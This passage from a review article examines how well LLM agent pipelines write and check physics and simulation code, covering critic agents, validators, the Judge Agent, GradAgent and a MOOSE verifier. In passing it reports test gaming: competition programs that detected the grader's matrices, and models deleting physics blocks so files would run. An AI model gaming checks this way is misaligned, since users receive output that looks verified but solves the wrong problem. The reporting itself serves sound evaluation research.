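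Pairing the two agents also contributes to the problem, whichever language model is used. The pipeline asks the Creator to fix whatever the Inspector flags and gives it no formal way to dispute a flag. A sound draft that is wrongly flagged therefore stays in the loop until the Creator changes it or the Inspector changes its verdict. How much damage a false alarm does depends on what the Creator changes in response. With the full prompts, most of the Opus Inspector's flags were also false alarms, yet all 30 of the pair's synthetic rubber models passed.

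In the names-only test, the change was probably harmless to the physics, for the reasons above, but a different response to the same flag would have been harmful. Suppose the Inspector wrongly objects that the neo-Hookean law has a stress of 2cI at rest. The Creator could cancel that stress by adding −2c(J − 1), which has no effect on incompressible rubber. It could also add −2c(tr F − 3), where tr F is the sum of the diagonal entries of F. Linden and colleagues warn against this kind of correction, written directly in F. Turning an undeformed block by 90 degrees reduces tr F from 3 to 1, and the law then assigns the block an energy of 4c, twice what the strip stores when pulled to double its length. Both corrections remove the supposed fault, so an Inspector that checks only for that fault would accept either.

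Tacke and colleagues got the Opus pair back to 90% by letting the Inspector run the validators when it was unsure. They did not restore the explanations.

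## Letting the critic run the checks

Tacke and colleagues gave the Inspector access to the validators by adding one sentence to its prompt, telling it that the tools were available and to use them only when genuinely unsure about a constraint. They also tried this with the full explanations, on brain tissue, pig skin, Treloar's rubber data and the synthetic rubber. Each configuration exported 120 models, 30 per dataset. The table gives the adherence rates for each backbone, the language model that played both roles.

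| Backbone | Creator alone | Creator and Inspector | Inspector can run the validators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi | 47% | 60% | 83% |
| Opus | 90% | 95% | 93% |

Access to the validators raised the rate at which Kimi exported sound models by 23 percentage points, more than the Inspector had raised it without them. Opus's rate fell by two points. That is two or three models out of 120 and could easily be chance, but the validators clearly didn't help Opus export more sound models.

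### Checking only what the critic doubts

The validators removed most of Opus's false alarms. In the random sample that Tacke and colleagues kept for analysis, 97% of the models that the Opus Inspector flagged without validators satisfied every constraint. With the validators, the number of extra networks that the Creator had to write and train because of a flag fell from about one per run to 0.08. For Kimi, that number rose from 0.2 to 1.6, and the share of its flags that were correct rose from 63% to 80%.

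False alarms can disappear without any gain in adherence. In the example of the 100 spring laws, the critic flagged 12 laws, four of them wrongly, and missed two faulty ones. Suppose it now runs a validator on each of the 12 before deciding. The four false alarms become passes, so precision rises from 67% to 100%. Recall stays at 80% because the critic doesn't test the two faulty laws it failed to flag. It now passes 92 laws, 90 of them sound, instead of 88 with 86 sound, so the share of passed laws that are sound is 98% in both cases.

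Opus behaved much like this critic, usually running just one or two validators per inspection. Without tools, it had mainly raised unfounded doubts about ellipticity, followed by energy normalisation and non-negativity, all of which the validators could settle. Most of the faulty models it approved with tools broke material symmetry, though some of these may have failed only on mirror images, which would be harmless. Tacke and colleagues explain that Opus sometimes skipped a validator because it was wrongly confident about that constraint. At other times, it tested a constraint that the model satisfied, and the pass gave it false confidence.

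Kimi also didn't follow the instruction, and ran either all the validators or none. A critic that runs all of them doesn't have to identify where it is uncertain, so much of Kimi's improvement comes from the validators and not from better judgement. If every model Kimi approved after a full set of tests was sound, and the others were sound 60% of the time, the same rate as without tools, then an adherence rate of 83% would mean that Kimi ran the full set on a little over half of the models it approved.

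Other researchers have studied more generally how a model's confidence can trigger tool use. According to the survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), the earliest methods have a language model draft an answer and call a tool only if its uncertainty is high. One such system, the Uncertainty-Aware Language Agent (2024), compares its confidence with a threshold chosen on a small calibration set. The Inspector had no such threshold and had to interpret "unsure" itself.

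A threshold works only if the confidence is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the verdicts given with 90% confidence are right. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes this as difficult when agents use tools. A model can be overconfident about its answer and underconfident about whether it needs a tool, or the reverse, so a single correction cannot fix both. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that web search made agents overconfident, while tools that execute code kept their confidence closer to their accuracy. This is encouraging for validators, but they can correct a critic's confidence only if the critic runs them.

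It may be unnecessary to ask the language model how sure it is. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) describes a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activations and predicts whether it needs a tool. The classifier was meant to save money, because ordinary agents call tools too often. In a physical audit, skipping a needed test is the more serious mistake, because it can let a faulty model through, whereas an unnecessary test only wastes some computing time. The method also needs access to the language model's internals, which users of Opus don't have.

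### Why not run every validator?

The Inspector could call the same validator programs that decided which models counted as sound. An Inspector that ran all nine on every draft, and approved only drafts that passed, would have an adherence rate of 100% by definition, even if it understood nothing about mechanics. Tacke and colleagues therefore told the Inspector to use the validators sparingly. They wanted to measure what the language models themselves understand, and whether they can tell when a task is beyond their ability.

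That is a good reason for an experimenter but not for an engineer who needs a model of rubber. Running the validators is hardly a burden, since Tacke and colleagues already ran them on every exported model to score it. Even their most expensive configuration cost less than a dollar per run in language-model calls. Someone who already has the validators should run all of them on every draft. The critic would still be useful for finding the line of code behind a failure and for checking constraints that have no validator.

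However, a perfect score would mean less under that arrangement, because the Creator would keep revising its program until it passed at the states used to grade it, and the program could still fail at others. The rubber model with a kink in its energy had passed every validator even though the Creator had not revised it to pass them. A fairer test would use a second set of deformations that neither the Creator nor the Inspector could try beforehand.

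### The same rule as text or as a program

Validators take time to write, so it matters how much they add to a written description of the same requirement. Ning, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rules to Tools* using SciCode, a benchmark of programming problems from scientific research. A DeepSeek model tried to repair programs that had failed the benchmark's tests. Its prompt described a set of checks, giving the function to call, the input, the relation that must hold and the permitted error for each. In half of the runs, the model could also call a finished program that carried out these checks. Hidden tests then graded the repaired programs.

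One problem requires computing the wave function of an electron in an atom, which must be zero at the outer edge of the calculation. The check on the faulty program returned 1 there. The model rewrote the part that integrates inwards from the edge, the check then returned 0, and the program passed all 14 of its graded steps. But both runs without the finished checks also solved this problem.

The group given only the text could run Python and write its own tests, which makes that result less surprising. The experiment therefore compares a measurement supplied to the group with one the group could make itself, whereas the Inspector without tools could only give an opinion. The table shows how many repairs succeeded, with two runs per problem in each group.

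| Problems | Text only | Text and finished checks |
|---|---|---|
| 8 new problems | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| 7 further new problems | 13 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| Both new sets together | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| 12 original problems | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| 5 of the original problems, with different faulty programs | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

This is very weak evidence for the finished checks. On the 15 new problems, they gained three repairs overall, with three problems favouring them, one favouring the text and eleven tied. If neither form had an advantage, a split at least as uneven as three to one would occur 62.5% of the time. On the first eight problems, the difference in success rates was 12.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −12.5 to 43.75. That difference disappears without problem 77, a molecular simulation. The two groups also completed the same average share of subtasks, 95.83%.

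For the seven further problems, the interval runs from 0 to 21.43 points. Its lower end is zero only because the text did not do better on any of them. If the true success rates were 87% and 97%, as the combined results suggest, an experiment would need roughly 120 independent repairs per group to detect the difference four times out of five.

The gap between 3 and 7 out of 10 is larger, and its interval of 10 to 70 points excludes zero. But it comes from only three problems, and Ning and colleagues had used all five problems while developing the checks. They also found a gap on fluid-flow problems, where 16 of 28 repairs succeeded with text and 21 of 28 with checks. The selection of problems favoured the checks, because it included only those that the model had already failed to repair from written advice.

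The checks also had a recall of only 20% on the new problems, flagging three of the 15 starting programs when all 15 were faulty. Problems 77 and 11, two of the three on which the finished checks did better, started with programs that passed every check. In the successful runs on problem 77, the model used its own Python code to repair the pressure calculation and the treatment of particles that leave one side of the simulated box and re-enter on the other. The improvement on that problem therefore didn't come from a check pointing to the fault.

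Ning and colleagues had tested the checks for the seven further problems beforehand. In those tests, the checks raised no false alarms on programs known to be correct and caught all seven planted faults. But they flagged only one of the seven programs that had failed without a planted fault. Each planted fault broke a relation that a check was designed to test, while most of the real faults did not. Testing a validator only on planted faults could therefore make it seem more reliable than it is.

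Across the new problems, the finished checks nearly doubled the computing time, from 779 to 1,460 seconds, but reduced the text the model wrote by about 5%. On a set of differential equations, they reduced the text by 31%, with almost the same number of successful repairs (24 of 24 against 23 of 24). Ning and colleagues did not record how long the checks took to write, so it is unclear whether using them saves anything overall.

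### Letting the model choose what to test

A language model can also write the check itself and leave only the verdict for ordinary code to calculate. *CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024) does this for statistical models, which can generate artificial data. GPT-4 Turbo reads the statistical model's code and a description of the dataset, then proposes a test statistic, which is a number calculated from the data that the statistical model might fail to reproduce. GPT-4 Turbo writes the test statistic as a short Python function.

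Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground and is more concentrated in basements. Suppose a model predicts the radon level from the uranium in the local soil but ignores which floor the reading came from. The critic might propose comparing the real and simulated data on the average basement reading minus the average first-floor reading. Say this difference is 0.6 in the real data. The program generates 1,000 artificial datasets from the fitted model and calculates the difference in each. Because the model treats both floors alike, the results all lie between −0.2 and 0.2. The p-value is the share of artificial datasets with a difference at least as large as the real one. None reaches 0.6, so the p-value is below 0.001.

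Suppose the critic also tests whether the readings vary more between counties than the model allows, and 30 of the 1,000 artificial datasets show at least as much variation as the real one. The p-value is 0.03, which would normally count as significant. But if the critic runs 24 independent tests on a perfectly good model, at least one p-value will fall below 0.05 about 71% of the time. CriticAL therefore applies the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. The corrected p-value is 0.72 for the objection about counties, which the program discards, and below 0.024 for the objection about floors, which it keeps.

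Li and colleagues ran this kind of test on artificial radon data with two irrelevant columns added, one for the county and one for the soil. Of 20 proposed criticisms, five survived. Four correctly pointed out that the model left out the floor variable, and the fifth noted that it got the range of radon levels wrong, which was true but didn't explain why. They also asked a language model to criticise the radon model directly from the data and predictions. It gave general advice, and the language model that revised the code in response often added the irrelevant columns too.

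In further tests on sound models and deliberately faulty ones, CriticAL's false alarm rate closely followed the chosen significance threshold. The user can therefore decide in advance how many false alarms to accept, which is its main advantage over a critic that gives opinions. CriticAL also found more of the real faults than a standard test of the mean and variance at the same false alarm rate.

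On real datasets, revisions based on the criticisms also outpredicted the original expert-written models by more than two standard errors in 82% of cases. Li and colleagues then compared CriticAL's revisions with those guided by a critic that, like the Inspector, read only the code. CriticAL won 53% of these comparisons by the same margin and lost 29%. For these experiments, however, they relaxed the significance threshold to 0.15 and reported the best of several revisions.

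CriticAL checks whether a model reproduces the data, not whether it obeys physical constraints. The faulty spring law F = 1 + 2x would pass, since its artificial readings at 2, 3 and 4 centimetres would look just like the real ones. The language model also never sees the data or the predictions. On a dataset about mesquite, a desert shrub, it gave poor criticism of models that could predict negative values for a quantity that is never negative. A simple validator would have caught the negative predictions.

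Two later systems use similar tests. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) adapts CriticAL for Auto-Psych, a system that develops theories of human judgement and tests them in online experiments. Its critic proposes eight test statistics, and only those with significant results go to a second agent, which writes new theories. In all three areas the researchers tried, Auto-Psych found theories that predicted people's answers better than leading ones from the literature. The researchers didn't compare the system with and without the critic, so these results don't show how much the critic contributed.

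Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration, Not Compilation*, used a fixed set of statistical checks instead of asking a language model to propose them. They tested 200 programs that ran without error but contained an unsuitable statistical model. The checks flagged 62% of them with no correct program to compare against, and 78% when the system also fitted a small library of standard models for comparison. In both cases they wrongly flagged 2% of correct programs. Conventional software tests, which checked only whether the program ran and returned numbers in the right format, flagged none of the 200.

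In their repair experiments, feedback from the statistical checks led to significantly more successful repairs than a review by a language model, on programs that language models had written from scratch. Reporting an uninformative pass, however, led to fewer repairs. When Xu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.6 only that its model might be wrong, it repaired 9 of 12 faulty programs, compared with 3 when they told it that the program had passed all the software tests.

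## Auditing simulation code: the Judge Agent and GradAgent

A constitutive model is a formula, so a validator can evaluate it directly. In a simulation, the solution method also needs checking, because computers can solve most physical equations only approximately, in small steps of time and space, and the method can be wrong even if the equations are right. *PDEAgent-Bench* (2026) tests how well language models write such solvers. Current systems produced working code for some of the problems, but their success dropped substantially when the answers also had to be accurate and the code fast enough.

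Suppose a flame contains a reactive molecule whose concentration y obeys y′ = −1000y, with time in seconds. The simplest method, explicit Euler, multiplies the current rate of change by the length of the time step, h, and adds the result to y. Each step multiplies y by 1 − 1000h. If h is 0.01 seconds, this factor is −9, and a concentration of 1 becomes −9, then 81, then −729. The true concentration is almost zero after the first step. The equation is right and the program runs without an error, but the answer is nonsense. With steps shorter than 0.002 seconds, y would shrink toward zero.

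### Well-posedness, convergence and error bounds

Numerical analysts have long had conditions for trusting such an answer. A problem is well-posed if it has exactly one solution and a small change in the data changes that solution only slightly. For example, the heat equation is ill-posed without a starting temperature, because each starting temperature leads to a different solution. A method converges if its answer approaches the exact solution as the steps shrink. An error bound is an upper limit on the difference between the computed and exact solutions.

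*A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (Yang, 2026) turned these conditions into automatic checks. The error bound multiplies the error from each stage of a computation by the most that later stages can amplify it, then adds the results. If the first stage has an error of at most 0.01, and the second can double that error and add 0.005, the total is at most 0.025.

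A bound is more useful than passed tests because it covers every input that satisfies its assumptions. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues, 2026) audited the top five entries in a competition for fast programs that factorise matrices, a routine step in many simulations. Some entrants had used AI coding agents. All five programs passed every accuracy test in the competition. On 1,050 further test cases from the organisers' own generator, the winner failed 155, two others failed about a third, and NVIDIA's standard routine failed none. Four of the five programs contained code to detect matrices from the generator and handle them differently.

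### One specification on its way through the gates

Yang's system has three agents. A plan agent turns a plain-English request into a specification, which lists the region to simulate, the equations, the boundary and initial conditions, the quantities to report, and the permitted error. The Judge applies five checks, called gates, to this specification before any solver runs. If the specification fails a gate, the plan agent can revise it up to three times, or the Judge rejects the problem. Once the specification passes, an execute agent writes and runs the solver, and the Judge audits the result.

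One test problem was to calculate how long a hot mixture of fuel and air takes to ignite. With GPT-4 Turbo as the plan and execute agents, the specification used the explicit Euler method. The fastest reaction in the mixture was 10¹⁰ times faster than the slowest, which makes the system "stiff". If the slowest reaction takes about a second, explicit Euler needs about five billion steps to simulate it. The Judge rejected the specification on the grounds that explicit Euler does not converge for stiff systems. The method does converge, but only with steps too short to be practical.

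GPT-4 Turbo then chose LSODA, a standard solver that can handle stiff systems, but set its error tolerance too loosely. The calculated ignition time was off by 18%, above the 10% limit. Yang attributes this to the language model, not the Judge. But the pipeline runs a solver only after the gates have passed the specification, so the gates did not stop this second mistake. In a separate comparison, the pipeline solved the same problem without the Judge, so the example illustrates how a gate works but doesn't show that this problem needed one.

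### Which checks are computed?

It is hard to tell how much of the Judge is ordinary code, because Yang describes its logic as deterministic and independent of the language model but also writes that a language model backs all three agents. One part, a 12-line function, is certainly code. It checks only that a specification has all six sections, a numerical tolerance and at least one mathematical expression, so it would accept a complete specification of the wrong problem.

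The company's page, Physics World Model, lists four checks that every run must pass. They are mostly bookkeeping: the specification is complete, the random seeds and software versions are recorded, the stored files are unaltered, and the run stayed within its time limit. The page labels the scientific conditions, including well-posedness and convergence, "Not runtime checks" and places them at the design stage and in the audit after the run.

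The table therefore classifies each check by its nature. The last column shows how many of Yang's 72 main test tasks the system solved without that check. With all checks in place, it solved 64.

| Check | What it looks for | Can ordinary code decide? | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | Terms that cannot be added, such as metres and seconds | Yes, once each quantity has a unit | 60 |
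| Edge and starting conditions | Missing or contradictory conditions | Often | 56 |
| Well-posedness | No single stable solution, or steps too long for the method | For standard equations and methods | 50 |
| Problem type | A problem treated as the wrong kind | Mostly a judgement | 62 |
| Cost | A permitted error too small for the computer to reach | Yes, as an estimate | 64 |
| Audit of the result | Lost mass, negative concentrations, broken symmetry | Mostly | 64 |

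The losses from removing each check alone add up to 28 tasks, close to the 26 lost when Yang removed them all. The checks therefore overlap little, so if the well-posedness gate makes a mistake, the others will rarely catch it.

Removing the audit did not reduce the number of successes by this measure, but six more results with visible physical faults went unnoticed. A result can have a small average error and still contain such a fault, such as a concentration that is accurate almost everywhere but falls below zero in one corner.

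### The 72 tasks from outside scientists

Twelve scientists at 12 institutions submitted the 72 tasks with their own solutions. An independent coordinator withheld the tasks until Yang had fixed the procedure. The system solved 64 of them (89%, with a 95% interval of 80% to 95%) and provided an error bound for each. Without the Judge, it solved 38 (53%). The Judge helped most on the hardest problems.

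| Difficulty | With the Judge | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 18 of 18 | 14 of 18 |
| Standard | 27 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Frontier | 19 of 24 | 7 of 24 |

This is the best evidence in the paper because outsiders chose the problems and checked the answers, but some of the gain may come from having several attempts. The tasks that fully succeeded went through 1.4 redesigns on average, and Yang did not compare the system with a version that had the same number of retries but not the Judge's reasons. Xu and colleagues found that a bare warning of a possible error can be enough to prompt a repair.

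Yang, the paper's only author, founded the company that develops the system and calls this a significant conflict of interest in the paper. Three outside researchers reran the 12 problems that Yang used to develop the checks and got similar results, but nobody has yet repeated the 72 tasks independently.

The error bounds also depend on the specification, because they limit the distance from the exact solution of its equations, whether or not those are the right equations. In a smaller trial, an astrophysicist asked about gas falling onto a compact object. The answer matched the classical formula to 0.3% but left out relativistic corrections, which the request hadn't mentioned. On 20 deliberately vague requests, the plan agent wrote incorrect equations four times. According to one passage, the Judge noticed all four, but another gives its catch rate as 75%, perhaps because a human had to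 resolve one of them. When a specification error goes unnoticed, checking the code against the specification can introduce the same error into the code, as Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*.

### From 42% to 1.5%

The paper's main result is a fall in silent failures from 42% without the Judge to 1.5% with it, across 134 cases: the 12 development problems, the 72 tasks from scientists, and 50 adversarial inputs that Yang designed. The paper reports 56 silent failures without the Judge, eight with only the gates, and two with the gates and the audit.

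The 1.5% silent-failure rate is consistent with eight unsuccessful tasks out of 72 because most of the eight did not fail silently. The Judge correctly rejected three ill-posed problems and turned away two ambiguous requests, and two other tasks ran out of memory. Only one task ended in a wrong answer, so at most one of the 72 failed silently. With one silent failure in 72, the true rate could still be as high as about 7.5%.

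The total of 56 is harder to reconstruct.

| Cases | Number | Unsuccessful without the Judge | Silent failures with the Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development problems | 12 | 5 (42%) | 0 |
| Scientists' tasks | 72 | 34 (47%) | 0 or 1 |
| Adversarial inputs | 50 | 17 (34%), by subtraction | 2 or 3 |
| All | 134 | 56 (42%) | 2 reported (1.5%) |

Yang reports no run of the adversarial inputs without the Judge, so the 17 comes from subtracting the other two groups' failures from 56. It would mean that inputs designed to break the system caused fewer failures than ordinary scientific tasks. The development problems alone also have a failure rate of 42%, which would produce 55.8 failures across all 134 cases, though the close match with 56 may be a coincidence. The paper says that logs of all the runs are public, so someone could recount the failures.

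The final 1.5% may also be slightly too low. The supplement's list of adversarial inputs includes three faults that the audit missed, not two. If the wrong answer among the 72 tasks was also silent, there were four failures, or 3%. The same list has ten cases that reached the audit with physical faults, although the headline result implies at most eight in the entire set. These discrepancies don't change the main finding that the Judge prevented many wrong answers. But the overall percentage depends on how many adversarial inputs Yang chose to include, so it doesn't predict how often a user would get a silently wrong result, and the 72 tasks are a better guide to that.

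### Where a problem has more than one solution

Both failures that Yang acknowledges occurred near bifurcations, where a small change in conditions makes a system switch to a different kind of behaviour. One involved buckling, and the other involved a fluid flow close to the speed at which its pattern changes.

An upright ruler pressed down from the top stays straight under a light load but buckles above a critical load, bowing to the left or right. The straight shape still satisfies the equations above the critical load, but it is unstable, like a pencil balanced on its tip. A solver that starts with a perfectly straight ruler can return this shape with all forces in balance. The straight shape would also do better on the audit's symmetry check than the real one, which bows to one side.

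The error bound helps little here because a slight initial bend grows by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − P/P_c) as the load P approaches the critical load P_c. This factor is 10 at 90% of the critical load and 100 at 99%, so a bound that includes it becomes too large to be useful. Above the critical load, the ruler has three possible shapes, so the problem is not well-posed by the usual definition. The gates missed this because they test the conditions only at the given parameters and don't search for other solutions.

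Yang proposes three further tests but has not yet tried them. The first would change the parameters by 5% and flag a large change in the answer. It could easily miss the error in the ruler simulation, because a solver that returns a straight shape at one load may also return one at a slightly different load. The second would repeat the simulation five times with small random disturbances. This should work better, since a slight sideways push makes the ruler bow. The third would calculate whether small disturbances grow, as they do for the straight ruler. They also grow in every correct simulation of turbulence, so this test could raise many false alarms.

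### GradAgent's five audits

GradAgent (Guo, Meng and colleagues, 2026) divides the checking more finely. The researchers used it to simulate vesicles, tiny fluid-filled sacs, with two-component membranes. A simulation must conserve the amount of each component and the volume of the sac, and the total energy must never rise unless something outside does work on the system.

A poor numerical method can break the energy rule even when the equations satisfy it. In the flame example, if y² is the energy, explicit Euler with a step of 0.01 seconds multiplies the energy by 81 at each step. Implicit Euler, which uses the rate of change at the end of the step, divides y by 1 + 1000h for a step of h seconds, so the energy falls for any h. Mathematicians call such a method unconditionally energy-stable. GradAgent's task was to find methods with this property for the vesicle equations and prove that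 they have it.

One agent derives the equations, another designs the method and writes the proofs, and a third writes and tests the program. Each audit ends in a pass, a request for revision or a rejection, and work moves on only after a pass.

| Audit | What it compares | An error it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The equations with the energy and assumptions behind them | A missing force that lets the vesicle gain energy from nothing |
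| Algorithm | The method and its proofs with the equations | A wrong sign in the proof that energy falls |
| Pre-code | The coding plan with the method | A plan that omits a required test |
| Fidelity | The program with the method | An old value where the method needs the new one, which turns implicit Euler into explicit Euler |
| Evidence | The test results with the claims | A "second-order" method whose error only halves when the time step halves, instead of falling to a quarter |

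The last two audits are supported by measurements. In the fidelity audit, the program must reproduce a known exact solution of the discretised equations. The algorithm audit is a language model reading proofs, with no measurements to support it. GPT-5.5 did all the specialist work and all the audits, but each audit ran in a separate context that excluded the conversation that had produced the work.

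One of GradAgent's six methods passed the algorithm audit without revision, and the other five each needed one to three revisions. The audit found wrong signs, a bound that scaled incorrectly, and gaps in the argument that energy exchanged between membrane and fluid cancels out. Catching these errors before anyone writes code is useful because a program can correctly implement a flawed method.

But Guo and colleagues demonstrate the audits without comparing the results with a run without audits or counting missed errors and false alarms. They give detailed findings only for the algorithm audit. Their one controlled comparison tests the effect of a library of knowledge from 20 published studies. Two of 12 candidate methods passed the audit without the library and six passed with it, but Guo and colleagues don't report how many candidates there were with the library, so the pass rates can't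 be compared.

The finished programs provide some independent evidence. Errors shrank with the time step at about the expected rates, and the calculated energy never rose in a test with four step lengths. However, that test gave the membrane the same stiffness everywhere, which left out one of the features that made the problem difficult. Four of the six methods also guarantee only that a modified energy, with auxiliary variables added, cannot rise, so the vesicle's actual energy might still rise.

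Research on ordinary engineering code supports having different agents write and check code. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, studied 249 runs in which agents tested and submitted their own code, but the code was wrong. In 28.5% of these runs, the tests contained the same error as the code. In an exploratory trial, separate coder and tester agents had an 88.8% chance of solving a task three times in a row, compared with at most 78.8% for the ordinary set-ups.

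Using a different language model as the checker may help further. The best coding model in that study succeeded in 87.1% of single attempts, but only 49.9% of the tests it wrote distinguished correct code from faulty code. The best test-writing model reached 82.6%. *Audit-Grade Harness for Agent-driven Scientific Computation Workflows* describes a system that lets users choose a different model as the verifier, but it presents three case studies and does not measure any gain.

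Separate contexts cannot fix a mistake made at the start. GradAgent's algorithm agent must treat the approved equations as its only description of the physics, and the program agent must do the same with the approved method. If the model audit misses an omitted term, GradAgent can still produce a stable method, code that matches it, and results that converge to a solution of the wrong equations.

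## Simulations that run but solve the wrong equations

The wrong equations may break no physical law, because they can describe a possible situation other than the one the user asked about. Such equations pass a check against physical constraints, so only a comparison with the specification can reveal the mistake.

### A heated wall without its heat source

Suppose someone wants to know the temperature inside a concrete wall one metre thick. The curing concrete releases heat at q = 800 watts per cubic metre and conducts it with k = 2 W/(m·K), and both faces stay at 20 °C. Once the temperature T has settled, it satisfies

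−kT″ = q,

where T″ is the second derivative of T across the wall. The solution is T = 20 + 200x(1 − x), with x the distance from one face in metres, so the middle of the wall reaches 70 °C.

If a language model writes the simulation and leaves out the heat source, the equation becomes −kT″ = 0, the solution is 20 °C everywhere, and the solver converges at once. Energy balances, since the wall produces no heat and loses none. Energy also balances in the correct simulation, where each square metre of wall produces 800 watts and loses 400 through each face. Both problems are well-posed, and a finer grid would not change the faulty answer.

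Song and colleagues automated the comparison with the specification for MOOSE, an open-source simulator for problems that combine several kinds of physics. A MOOSE user writes an input file of named blocks, and each block called a kernel adds a term to an equation. MOOSE works with an integrated version of the equation, which for the wall is

∫ψ′kT′ dx − ∫ψq dx = 0

for every smooth function ψ that is zero at both faces. The kernel HeatConduction supplies the first integral and HeatSource the second, so a list of the kernels is also a list of the terms.

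The verifier looks up each kernel in a table compiled mainly from MOOSE's source code. It records the variable the term acts on, the coefficient, and any other variable the term depends on. It treats boundary and initial conditions similarly, then compares everything with the specification, item by item. All of this is ordinary code, and it needs neither a solver run nor a language model's verdict. For the wall, the result might look like this:

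| Item | Specification | Generated file | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat conduction | k = 2 | k = 2 | Satisfied |
| Heat source | 800 W/m³ | None | Violated |
| Left face | Fixed at 20 °C | Fixed at 20 °C | Satisfied |
| Right face | Fixed at 20 °C | Fixed, by a formula the verifier can't evaluate | Unresolved |
| Time | Steady | Steady | Satisfied |

The third verdict, "unresolved", spares the verifier from guessing. It also tells whoever repairs the file that the item may already be correct.

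Couplings between equations matter as much as source terms. One request described a substance that decays into a second substance. The generated file included both substances but omitted the term coupling them, so the second evolved as if the first didn't exist. The file also fixed the second substance's value at a boundary that should have had no flux. MOOSE ran the file without an error.

### The same physics in a different file

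Two input files can look different and still encode the same problem. A simpler program that compares their blocks directly would flag many harmless differences, so Song and colleagues tested whether their verifier could ignore them. They applied 2,275 automatic changes to 220 expert-written input files, one for each request in their benchmark.

Of these, 962 did not change the physics; for example, they renamed a variable or moved a constant to another block. The verifier's verdict stayed the same for all 962, whereas a direct comparison of blocks raised a false alarm on 742. The other 1,313 changes altered the physics, and the verifier passed none of them. It flagged 1,286, left nine unresolved, and could no longer reconstruct an equation in the remaining 18.

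These faults were planted, though, and Ning and colleagues found that checks can catch every planted fault and still miss most real ones. A better test is whether the verdict on a file written by a language model predicts the error in that file's solution. Song and colleagues ran the files that three language models wrote for 98 of the requests and compared the results with the experts' solutions. Only 120 of the 294 files gave comparable results.

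Of the 63 files the verifier flagged, 56 were off by more than 1%, and the median error was 193%. Of the 48 it passed, 42 were within 1%. One flag was a false alarm on a file that treated an elastic bar as an equivalent diffusion problem.

Two of the files the verifier passed had errors of about 100% even though their equations were right. Their grid cells were 1 to 5 mm wide, too coarse to resolve a layer in the solution about 0.3 mm thick. The experts' files had the same defect, so neither set of results was reliable. The verifier doesn't examine the grid, so catching this defect requires convergence tests like those the Judge Agent requires.

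### How often running code holds the wrong physics

For the main count, three language models each wrote one file per request, with no help beyond the request. In the table, a file counts as running if MOOSE started to solve it without an early error, whether or not the solve converged.

| Language model | Running files, of 220 | Violation | Unresolved | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 145 | 59 (41%) | 27 | 59 |
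| GPT-5.4 | 112 | 66 (59%) | 13 | 33 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 91 | 55 (60%) | 6 | 30 |

Of the 348 files that ran, 180 (52%) differed from what the user had asked for. Claude had the lowest error rate but produced slightly more running files with violations than DeepSeek, because more of its files ran. Song and colleagues did not count differences in initial values for steady problems, where these values only give the solver a starting guess. They added that rule after looking at early results, and without it the total would be 199.

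Wrong coefficients appeared in 104 of the 180 files and wrong boundary conditions in 83. Only 30 had a wrong, missing or extra term, like the wall's missing heat source. Many files had several of these faults.

Small numerical mistakes can be harder to notice than large ones. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) gives an example from molecular dynamics in which the user asks for a time step of 2 femtoseconds. A step of 10 femtoseconds crashes the simulation immediately, but a step of 3 lets it finish and corrupts the thermodynamics.

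How often these errors occur depends heavily on the task and on how much help the language model gets. In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry*, Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write simulations of mechanisms such as pendulums, vehicles and robot arms, and included documentation for the simulator's components in the prompts. They then automatically compared each program's structure, parameters and computed motion with an expert's version.

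The eight best open-weight models were tested on 50 kinds of rigid-body task, each with 20 random sets of parameters. Their programs ran in 90.1% of cases and passed every comparison in 73.0%. Gerstmayr and colleagues describe the 17.1% that ran but failed at least one comparison as executable models with physical or kinematic errors that are hard to detect.

That figure is probably a little too high. The computed motion matched the expert's in 77.5% of cases, so 12.6% of the programs ran but computed a different motion. The remaining 4.5% computed the right motion but failed another comparison. Some of these may be sound, because two different arrangements of springs and dampers can be equivalent, and a program also failed if the language model had not first selected every required component from a list. By the same calculation, Claude Opus 4.8's programs ran but failed at least one comparison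 in 8.3% of cases, including 3.6% in which the motion was different.

In a harder task, the language models had to stand a table on the ground, with its position measured from the centre of the tabletop. The correct height is the height of the legs plus half the thickness of the top, but many models used only the height of the legs. If the top is 4 cm thick, this error makes the simulation start with the feet 2 cm below the floor.

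### Repairing a file against its specification

Error messages from the simulator are a poor guide to repair because the easiest way to remove an error is often to delete the block that causes it. In one elasticity problem, the stress terms referred to a material property that the file didn't define, so the language model removed them, leaving a file with no physics in it. In another experiment, Song and colleagues asked for files that were easy to run. The number that ran rose from 4 to 16 out of 20, but the new file for a problem about carbon diffusing into hot steel left out the carbon.

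The first version of their study, from May 2026, reported that when only the simulator guided repair, 39% to 40% of all 220 requests ended with a file that ran but matched the specification poorly. With the verifier's feedback, 28% to 31% did. The gain can't be attributed to the feedback alone, because the two procedures also wrote their first drafts differently, and the verifier procedure kept a revision only if the verifier's score improved.

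A later revision of the study made a fairer comparison. GPT-5.4 and six language models that were not in the main count each extracted a specification from every request and wrote a first file. This brought the total to 2,200 generated files from ten model settings, with GPT-5.4 counted twice. Each model then repaired the same first file under several conditions, with one attempt per condition. In one condition it reviewed its file against the request and the specification, and in another it received the verifier's list of violations. Including the follow-up experiments, Song and colleagues scored 9,380 repair outcomes.

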